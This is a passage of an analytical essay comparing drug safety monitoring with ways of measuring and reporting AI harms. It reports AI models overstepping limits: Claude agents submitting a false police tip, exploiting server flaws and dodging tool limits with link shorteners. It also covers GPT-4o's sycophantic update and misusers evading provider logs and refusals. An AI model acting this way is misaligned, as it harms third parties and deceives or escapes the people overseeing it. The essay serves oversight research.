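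Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for rare events and cannot observe what people do after a conversation. Their published results also leave out business customers and companies that build products on Claude. If the insurer's assistant in Ghent had run on Claude, those results would not have included the methotrexate answer, and Clio could not have observed the hospital admission in any case. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size, includes some of this business traffic and can trace results to accounts, but it does not publish those results.

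OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of particular problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

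OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so the first row represents about 560,000 people and the second about 1.2 million. Most of them may already have been ill or suicidal, and some may have received good advice, so these figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

Judging whether 0.15% is high requires a background rate, but a weekly figure is hard to compare with one. The share over a year is also 0.15% if the same people show signs every week, but approaches 8% if they are different people each week. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, which lies between the two. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how many users show such signs in a month or a year.

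OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones. Tracking a trend would require OpenAI to run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

### When one conversation in 10,000 is harmful

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method at Anthropic. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

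On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic built self-assessment mainly to find deliberate misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting dangerous medical advice.

If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the method would flag 78 of them. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Only 78 of the 10,077 flags, or 0.8%, would be correct. At ten million conversations a day, reviewers would face about 100,000 flags, fewer than 800 of them correct.

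A second, independent check helps a great deal. If it also had a false-positive rate of 1% and caught 90% of the harmful conversations, about 70 correct flags and 100 false ones would remain, so 41% of flags would be correct. But two AI classifiers are likely to misclassify the same conversations. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and a second model might well make the same mistake. If the second check removed only 80% of the false flags, about 2,000 would remain and 3% of flags would be correct.

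Analysts can estimate a rate even when some flags are wrong, because they can subtract the expected false positives. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate they assume. In the example, 1.008% of conversations are flagged. If analysts use the true false-positive rate of 1%, they correctly estimate that 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful. Assuming 0.9% would raise the estimate to 14 in 10,000, and assuming 1.1% would make it negative. OpenAI makes the same comparison with medical tests for rare diseases and rightly warns about small differences in measurement.

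Reading a random sample of flagged conversations is a better way to find out how many are harmful, but it does not show how many harmful conversations the method missed. In the example, 22 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about 45,000 to find one. This is presumably why Zhang and colleagues used a stronger classifier as their standard. Their 78% is therefore a share of what that classifier caught, and the share of all harmful conversations will be lower if both methods miss the same ones.

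### Why self-driving cars have usable rates

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats reported AI incidents as epidemiologists treat reported cases of a disease, as a delayed and incomplete count of the actual number. It sorts each kind of incident into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phase is supposed to depend on the rate of incidents per unit of use, so that growth in use is not mistaken for growing danger.

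Self-driving cars in California are one of the few cases where regulators have the data to calculate a rate of harm. Companies that test them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. This gives regulators a defined event (a collision), a unit of exposure (a mile driven) and a short list of companies that must report both. Collisions also involve the car directly, while harm linked to a chatbot usually happens outside the conversation.

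The researchers used these records to check how well the AI Incident Database alone would have tracked self-driving collisions. Since 2019, the database had recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state had recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When the researchers used each source separately to assign each month a phase, the phases agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a kappa of 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Newspapers cover self-driving crashes closely, so press-based counts of AI harms that get less coverage are unlikely to do better.

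Adjusting for mileage also changed the interpretation. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was about flat, while incidents per million miles fell. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer, but it does undermine the claim that they became less safe.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot assign the phases and that panels of experts should do so using the statistics. In their own demonstration, they identified the main changes in California from press reports and knowledge of the industry, but they already had the state's records, so the test was not blind. A panel that had never seen the collision data would provide better evidence.

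The researchers' second case, deepfakes, has no direct measure of use comparable to miles driven. They estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, halving each bookmark's weight every two years. By that measure, the risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high. Bookmarks are a weak substitute for use, since one person may make a thousand fakes and another none. The software also has no operator who could count the fakes.

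Chatbots are closer to cars in this respect, because a few companies run most of them and could report their use. The companies would still have to agree on a unit for measuring use. Suppose harms per user rise by 50% in a year while each user's conversations double. Harms per conversation then fall by 25%, and a company could truthfully announce an improvement. Regulators should ask for the number of users, conversations and hours of use together.

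### Finding out what happened to the user

A provider could survey a random sample of users a week after they sought advice on a medicine, asking whether they followed the advice and whether they needed medical care. Asking people who had used a search engine the same questions would give a background rate. However, people who had a bad experience may be more willing to answer, and those who died or are seriously ill cannot, so surveys are best for measuring harms of moderate severity.

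Linking users' accounts to their health records, with their consent, would capture hospital admissions and deaths. A trusted body would match the accounts to the medical files, and researchers would receive the matched data without names. This is easiest in countries such as Denmark and Finland, where a personal identity number connects most public records. If 2 in 1,000 users a year are admitted to hospital in a mental health crisis, a sequential test would have about an even chance of detecting a 50% increase among 17,000 people followed for a year, so the study would not need millions of participants. The people who consent may differ from those who refuse, and distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study would need a good comparison group.

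Clinics can also start with the harm and ask patients about their AI use. Suppose a group of hospitals sees 60 patients who took a medicine at the wrong dose, and 18 of them had asked a chatbot how to take it. Of 240 patients who took the same medicine correctly, 36 had asked. The odds ratio is (18/42) / (36/204), or 2.4. This design needs no data from any AI provider and works for models that run on a user's own computer. Its main weakness is that it relies on memory, and a patient who has come to harm will search harder for a reason. Checking the chat history on patients' phones, with permission, would help.

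Asking such questions at a fixed sample of hospitals could produce national estimates. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has long done this for injuries from consumer products such as ladders and toys. Staff at about 100 hospitals code emergency visits by the product involved, and statisticians use the results to estimate national totals. If each visit in the sample stands for about 50, then 40 visits that followed advice from an AI system would suggest 2,000 nationally. This calculation relies on a known sampling fraction, which spontaneous reports lack. But doctors would have to ask whether patients followed AI advice and record the answers, which few do now.

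### Missing records and self-measurement

Privacy limits how closely anyone can examine users' conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Before Anthropic released summaries to outside researchers in 2026, it gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the team identified nobody, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. This will protect users better but hide more of the small clusters in which a new harm would first appear.

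Certain business customers pay for "zero retention", under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool that searches for misuse by these customers while the data stay in the customer's own cloud. This resembles Sentinel, and the same arrangement could be used to count harms as well as misuse. Nothing similar exists for models that people download and run themselves, so regulators have to rely on clinics, surveys and reports for those.

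The companies with the best data are measuring their own products. OpenAI decides which signs count as suicidal planning and which replies count as failures. It reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%. When it asked clinicians to compare replies in difficult conversations, they found reductions of 39% to 52% against an older model. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. The two sets of reductions do not contradict each other, because the comparisons used different conversations and baselines, but a company can choose which to emphasize.

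Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic ran the analysis and returned summaries and counts. It could review the results for privacy, confidentiality, accuracy and information that would help people misuse Claude, but had no other say over the findings. The Stanford group found that people had delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, most often when seeking professional guidance on matters such as law or money. A regulator would want this kind of measure of exposure before estimating any harm from bad advice.

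The pilot also exposed a weakness of analyzing conversations that nobody can read. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch without the originals. It removed one set of results from the Oxford study for this reason. Anthropic also warns that if a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even where none exists, so the results will overstate harm. Researchers should always allow the answer "nothing notable".

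A regulator could make the pilot more like Sentinel by writing one set of questions and requiring every large provider to answer them using its own logs. The main difference is that AI providers would be reporting on themselves, whereas the insurers in Sentinel do not make the drugs they are asked about. The regulator would therefore need a way to test the providers' answers. It could have an auditor add 1,000 invented conversations to each provider's logs, some containing dangerous advice, and check how many of the dangerous ones the provider counted. This would also directly estimate the share of harmful conversations the method misses, at least for the kinds of harm the auditor thought to invent.

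## Covering deliberate misuse, autonomous actions and rare catastrophes

Spontaneous reporting works only if somebody notices a harm, links it to a product and wants others to know. The woman in Cork met all three conditions because she had visible jaundice, a new drug to suspect and nothing to lose by reporting. Suppose 60% of patients notice a reaction, 40% of those suspect the drug, and 25% of those report it. The regulator then hears of 6% of reactions. An easier form might raise the last share to 50% and the total to 12%, but it can't help with reactions that nobody links to the product.

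For some of the most serious harms from AI, a condition that drug safety reporting depends on fails completely. Criminals who use a model don't want anyone to know. People affected by an AI agent may think it is a human. And if a harm could kill thousands of people, regulators have to act before the first reports arrive.

### When the user is the wrongdoer

A drug usually harms the person who takes it, whereas deliberate misuse of AI gives the user what they wanted and harms somebody else. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* describes a 2025 extortion scheme in which a criminal used Claude against at least 17 organisations within a month, including health care providers and emergency services. A hospital that receives a ransom demand knows about the theft, but it usually can't tell whether the thief worked with a chatbot or a team of programmers, so it has no reason to report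 it to the chatbot's provider.

Some victims of misuse can't report it because they don't know it happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas running on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, who paid for extra messages. The studio hired real people for video calls and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

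Anthropic also explains how it found many of its cases, including nine influence operations, in which governments, companies or political groups secretly spread propaganda. It found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, one in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and one in Kenya after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender. It does not credit any of the nine discoveries to a victim or an ordinary user.

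These cases show that a provider can find misuse without users' reports. They do not show whether it finds most misuse, and they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new and could not include operations it missed. OpenAI and Google publish similar accounts with the same limitation.

AI providers do have one advantage, which is that they may see a propaganda campaign while people are still planning it and writing the posts. A social media company usually sees the propaganda once it is circulating. Anthropic can't see what happens to material after it leaves Claude, so it used public research and other companies' data to judge how far each campaign had spread.

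Misusers also find ways around a provider's logs:

- The instructions for the dating personas looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A classifier that reads conversations one at a time would miss it, so analysts also have to look for patterns across accounts.
- A hacker who attacked European political parties worked for a month on stolen access keys. The activity therefore appeared under the names of legitimate customers.
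- Virus researchers in countries where Anthropic offers no service reached Claude through a platform that used a zero-retention service to hide their requests. Anthropic discovered the platform only because a classifier blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and staff then investigated where the request had come from.

### How drug regulators monitor abuse

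Drug regulators have a similar problem with abuse, in which people take a medicine to get high, and diversion, in which medicines move from the legal supply to the black market. People who abuse or illegally sell medicines are unlikely to submit Yellow Card reports, so regulators rely on surveys and on organisations that encounter drug abuse in the course of other work.

| Source | How the evidence arises | What it misses | Possible counterpart for AI |
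|---|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | People call for advice on treatment, and staff record the drug and whether the use was deliberate | Users who need no help, or who die before anyone calls | Banks' fraud desks; security firms that victims hire after an attack |
| Anonymous surveys | Researchers question a sample of the population | People who conceal their use or are hard to reach | Surveys about people's own misuse of AI |
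| Seizures | Police send confiscated drugs to a laboratory | Drugs in places where police don't look | Malware and scam scripts that investigators recover |

American poison centres handle about two million cases a year, most of them accidents. Their staff can distinguish abuse from a child's mistake because they ask the caller what happened. No single source is reliable enough, so researchers check whether several show the same trend. The RADARS system combines calls to poison centres with surveys, data from treatment clinics and reports from police who investigate drug diversion. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, set it up in 2001, and a public health authority in Denver has run it independently since 2006.

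In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that is harder to crush. In the RADARS data, calls to poison centres about abuse of this type of painkiller fell 38%, and police reports of diversion fell 53%. But when Theodore Cicero and colleagues interviewed people in treatment for opioid dependence, they found that 66% of those who had abused both versions had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. A company that monitored only its own product would have seen these declines but not the switch to other opioids.

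Anthropic found a similar switch among the virus researchers. The developers of their platform added a function that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Misuse could then fall in Anthropic's logs while the research continued unchanged. Detecting this requires data from several providers, or evidence that doesn't depend on any of them.

Organisations already collect much of the data such a system would need. Banks record fraud, and security firms analyse malware, some of which contains the prompts or access keys its developers used. The Code of Practice lists monitoring known malware as an example method. But these organisations would all need to record whether AI played a part, and on what evidence, and report this to one body. The answer would often be "unknown", because a fluent scam message looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

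### When nobody knows that an AI acted

Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

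Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

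The police could not have reported this incident to Anthropic, because even a detective who had read the tip would have suspected a hoaxer rather than a language model. A legal deadline could shorten the nine or ten days between discovery and notification, but not the 72 days before discovery, because a deadline starts only when the company knows what happened. Anthropic could realistically have found the tip sooner only by monitoring its own tests better.

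Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other actions on real websites. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic has notified each agency and considers the real-world impact minimal. The site owners' server records may well contain the requests, but an automated request from Claude can look like one from any other program.

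Even the company that holds the logs can miss such events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

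Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic published this result on 9 September and discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. It considers the tip much less serious, and a search for break-ins could easily miss a politely worded form. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases it described in its tests of them. This is a weak test because the company already knew which cases the tools had to block.

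Outside testers provide another source of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This is not an estimate of the rate in normal use, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The tests do show a tendency worth checking for in ordinary customers' logs.

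Website owners could report more of these actions if they could recognise them. Some AI agents already attach a digital signature to their requests that identifies the provider, and others could do the same. An owner who found an odd entry in the site's logs could then contact the right company, much as an investigator uses a batch number to trace a drug. But a signature doesn't help if nobody at the company reads the owner's message, or if an agent that has escaped its controls stops signing its requests.

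Post-market monitoring starts only when a model is released, so it doesn't fully cover these events. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it wrote the tip, but Anthropic was testing it internally. The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, before its release. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, signatories also commit to simpler evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a stage of development or a change in the tools the model can use. These evaluations might show that a model tends to work around restrictions, but they wouldn't show that it had already sent something to the police.

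### Learning from near misses

Regulators accept that some patients will suffer before a rare side effect comes to light, but they can't accept this for an event that could kill thousands of people. The lack of an AI catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT's release is also little reassurance. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate of up to three catastrophes every four years. This limit assumes that the risk has stayed constant, which may not be true because the models have become far more capable.

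Near-miss reporting collects cases where harm almost happened. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

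The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to collect reports of such mistakes in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, the space agency, took over the task with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Three rules encourage pilots, controllers and others to report:

- **Confidentiality.** NASA's analysts can telephone the reporter with questions. They then return the part of the form with the reporter's name and remove identifying details from the rest.
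- **Limited immunity.** The FAA waives the penalty for an unintentional mistake reported within ten days, unless it has found another violation in the previous five years. It can still record the violation, and accidents and crimes don't qualify.
- **A separate recipient.** NASA has no power to punish pilots. The FAA pays for the system but receives reports only after NASA has removed the names.

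The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA states that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Its analysts alert the people who can correct hazards such as confusing charts or runway markings. Britain set up a similar scheme in 1982, and other countries followed. It is harder to tell how many accidents the system has prevented, because the FAA also began to require equipment that warns airline crews when they fly too close to the ground, and later systems to prevent collisions. Pilots at every American airline could report to NASA, so researchers have no comparison group.

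Near-miss counts can also rise without any increase in danger. In the 1980s the FAA installed software that automatically recorded when controllers let aircraft come too close together. Michal Tamuz found that pilots then sent NASA more reports. Pilots who expected the FAA to learn of a mistake probably reported it to get immunity.

Even a complete count of near misses would not give the rate of accidents. Suppose people make 10,000 attempts a year to get help with a catastrophic attack. The model fails to refuse 1 in 50, and a separate filter misses 1 in 50 of those. Four attempts a year then get past both safeguards, and only a human reviewer can stop them.

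| Invented figures | Reviewer misses 1 in 50 | Reviewer misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses a year | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Successful attempts a year | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Average time between successful attempts | 12.5 years | 2.5 years |

The risk is five times as high in the right-hand column, but nobody could tell the two columns apart by counting near misses for a few years. The reviewer might well do worse if the requests that deceive the model and the filter also deceive people. A safety team would learn more from reading the four cases closely and testing the reviewer with similar ones than from counting them. Airlines likewise did not need a rate to learn from the near miss at Dulles, because one widely shared report could have warned the TWA crew.

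Minor events can also be a poor guide to major ones because they have different causes. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Managers could infer little about the risk of an explosion from a drop in slips and falls. An AI provider could similarly reduce rude or mistaken answers without getting better at preventing a model from escaping its controls.

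### Near misses under the Code

The Code of Practice treats near misses only as supporting data in reports on serious incidents, so a provider with many near misses but no serious incident doesn't have to report them under Commitment 9. The AI Office may still learn of them if they lead the provider to change its assessment of a systemic risk and update its risk report.

A recital in the Code gives a good reason to go further. It warns that relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a provider learns of a serious incident, so providers need to record it beforehand. The same applies to the warning signs that precede a catastrophe, and other providers can learn from them only if somebody shares them.

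The Code's other methods cover part of each gap.

| Gap | Most useful methods | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Analysis of logs; information on breaches of use restrictions; monitoring of malware and forums | Misuse under zero retention or on downloaded models |
| Autonomous actions | Monitoring of the model's private reasoning; analysis of logs; anonymous reporting channels for employees | Actions before release; actions in systems that nobody logs |
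| Rare catastrophes | Independent evaluators; bug bounties; evaluations at trigger points | Dangers that nobody thought to test |

For catastrophes, the Code relies mainly on measures taken before any case occurs. Providers define tiers of systemic risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when their models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. This approach depends on the providers' tests and forecasts, which the AI Office could check against evidence from near misses.

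Gailmard and colleagues include near misses among the events that reporting systems should collect. They also mention a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, which the White House recommended in July 2025. Such a centre could receive near-miss reports without also imposing fines, although its focus on security would leave out other kinds of near miss. In Europe the AI Office both receives reports and imposes fines, so it would be better for a separate body to receive near-miss reports.

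Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. Removing a pilot's name works because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. The Code's safety rules are meant for only a handful of providers, so a detailed account of an unusual failure could identify the company, or even the team. The recipient could delay publication and combine similar cases, but it would have to warn other providers at once about an urgent danger, even if they guessed the source. Protecting individual employees would therefore matter more than hiding the company's name. As in aviation, that protection should not cover deliberate violations or events in which people were hurt.

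## Acting on a confirmed signal

In the invented Sentinel example, people who took the new antifungal had about two more liver injuries per 10,000 than people who took an older one. A regulator that accepts this result still has to decide what to do. It could add a sentence to the leaflet, require blood tests, limit the drug to patients for whom the older one hasn't worked, or take it off the market.

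### From signal to decision

In the EU, the European Medicines Agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) recommends which action to take. Its members are mainly experts from the national regulators, with a few who represent doctors and patients. The agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* sets out the steps between detecting a signal and acting on it.

| Step | Question | Who answers it | Usual time |
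|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Is there enough evidence of a possible new link, or of a change in a known one? | The agency or a national regulator | Not fixed |
| Confirmation | Should PRAC examine the signal? | The PRAC member or country responsible for the drug | 30 days |
| Priority | How urgent is it, and does it need a full assessment? | PRAC | A monthly meeting |
| Assessment | Does all the evidence point to a new or changed risk? | PRAC, after companies send their data | Two months for the data, two for the assessment |
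| Recommendation | What should change? | PRAC | After each round of assessment |

"Confirmed" means only that the committee should investigate, not that the drug caused the harm. Priority depends on how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, what happens to patients who stop taking it, and whether they have another treatment. In an emergency, regulators can act before the assessment ends.

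PRAC can close a signal, ask for more data, require the company to run a study, change the product information, write to doctors or start a referral, a full EU review that can end in restriction or withdrawal of the drug. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the committee assessed 60 confirmed signals in 2025. Of these, 26 led to new product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a referral and 21 were still open at the end of the year. Agency staff had validated 33 of the 60 after reviewing 1,201 potential signals for drugs with an EU-wide licence, so roughly 1 in 36 of the potential signals they reviewed reached the committee.

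A signal can also lead to looser rules. Patients on the antipsychotic clozapine need regular blood tests because the drug can destroy white blood cells. In 2025 PRAC reassessed this risk, found that it is concentrated early in treatment, and recommended fewer tests for long-term patients.

*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals that PRAC had settled between 2012 and 2016. Of these, 101 led to new product information, and the committee closed the other 71 with only routine monitoring. Of the 20 signals supported by three or more kinds of evidence, such as case reports, trials and animal studies, 18 led to a change. A change was also more likely when there was a plausible mechanism, the harm was serious or the drug was less than about five years old. A high disproportionality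 ratio did not make a change more likely, as the committee changed the information for 56% of signals with a high ratio and 60% of the others. The ratios are still useful because they help to select which signals the committee sees.

### Periodic reports and frequency bands

Drug companies also have to review each drug at set intervals, whether or not anyone has found a signal. In the EU, they normally submit a periodic safety update report every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators can set a different timetable for a particular substance. In each report, the company weighs the drug's benefits against what it has learned about the harms. It also lists the signals it investigated and rejected, so that regulators can check its judgement. The European Medicines Agency (2026) points out that urgent safety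 information has to go through faster channels.

Once regulators accept that a drug causes a reaction, the product information lists it under one of six headings.

| Heading | Patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
| Not known | The data do not allow an estimate |

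Liver injury from the antifungal, at 3.5 per 10,000 users, would count as "rare". Spontaneous reports cannot provide such a rate, so if a reaction is known only from them, EU guidance lets companies estimate its frequency by applying the rule of three to the trials. If none of 6,000 trial participants had the reaction, at most about 1 in 2,000 patients will have it, so it also counts as "rare".

AI providers could publish known failures in the same way, which would give them the list of expected harms that they now lack. They would have to state whether each frequency is per conversation or per user. A failure that occurs in 1 in 20,000 conversations is "very rare" per conversation, but someone who has 400 conversations a year has about a 2% chance of encountering it at least once that year, which makes it "common" per user.

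### Six years from first report to withdrawal

Withdrawing a drug is the most drastic decision, and regulators have often been slow to take it. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs withdrawn between 1950 and 2014. The table gives the median delays, with the range for the middle half of drugs in brackets.

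| Interval | All 462 drugs | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

Part of the apparent improvement for newer drugs comes from the study's cutoff date. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if some country withdrew it within about nine years, so slower withdrawals of recent drugs are missing. Onakpoya and colleagues found that reactions are now detected sooner, but that the delay between the first report and withdrawal has not shortened consistently.

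For 330 of the 462 drugs (71%, though the paper's abstract gives 72%), the best evidence before withdrawal came from case reports. That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% (9 of 26) for those launched between 2000 and 2008. Only 43 drugs (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in a single country. Countries surely disagreed over the same evidence in some cases, but a country cannot withdraw a drug it never approved, and Onakpoya and colleagues had no data on where each drug had been on sale.

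The study shows that regulators frequently act on case reports, but it doesn't show whether they are right to. It includes only withdrawn drugs, so it cannot show how often similar reports about other drugs came to nothing. PRAC also relies on case reports for milder measures. Insani and colleagues found that 43% of the signals that led to new product information were based on case reports alone.

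### The cost of a false alarm

Bendectin, a pill for nausea in pregnancy, shows what can go wrong when a company withdraws a drug without good evidence of harm. From the late 1960s, some doctors and parents suspected that it caused birth defects, a natural fear after thalidomide. Its American maker stopped selling it in 1983 because of lawsuits, not on the FDA's orders. Large studies found no increase in birth defects among women who had taken it. After the withdrawal, the rate of birth defects did not fall, but hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

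How much evidence a regulator needs before suspending a drug depends on what patients would lose without it. Suppose a drug prevents 20 hospital admissions a month, and a suspected reaction, if real, causes 100. Suspending the drug reduces admissions on average only if the suspicion has more than a 20% chance of being right. If another drug would prevent 18 of the 20, suspension gives up only 2 prevented admissions a month, and the threshold drops to 2%. But most suspensions at that level would turn out to be unnecessary, and patients who see many false alarms may ignore a real one.

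A temporary restriction does less harm than a withdrawal if the suspicion is wrong. European regulators received reports that older people had fallen seriously ill after being given a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. In May 2025 they told doctors not to give it to anyone aged 65 or over while PRAC reviewed the evidence. Two months later PRAC lifted the age limit, but advised doctors to vaccinate people of any age only if they faced a significant risk of infection.

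### GPT-4o and the flattering update

AI providers can often act on even weaker evidence, because the previous version of a model does nearly everything the new one does. The best-documented case is OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025. The company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it praised virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations about hunger. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* quotes the reply: "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

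According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty update for about five days. PRAC's standard assessment alone takes four months, and a provider may replace a model twice in that time.

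Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users liked it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of truth or their interests. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' ratings over the testers' judgment. The ratings were a poor check because the update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which can favour agreeable answers.

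OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called this version too sycophantic, and that managers released it anyway because users came back to it more often. If that report is right, better tests would not have been enough, because the company already had the evidence and chose to launch.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to:

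- test for sycophancy before release;
- treat problems of behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even without a precise measurement;
- let volunteers try some updates early;
- announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

These are sensible changes, but OpenAI alone decides whether a launch meets them.

The rollback also restored the March version, which The Decoder notes was sycophantic too. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March, weeks before the update, from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Users noticed the sudden change in April because they could compare the model with the one they had used the week before. That comparison doesn't reveal a fault present in both versions, and a rollback doesn't remove it.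 Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

### What a withdrawal removes, and what it leaves

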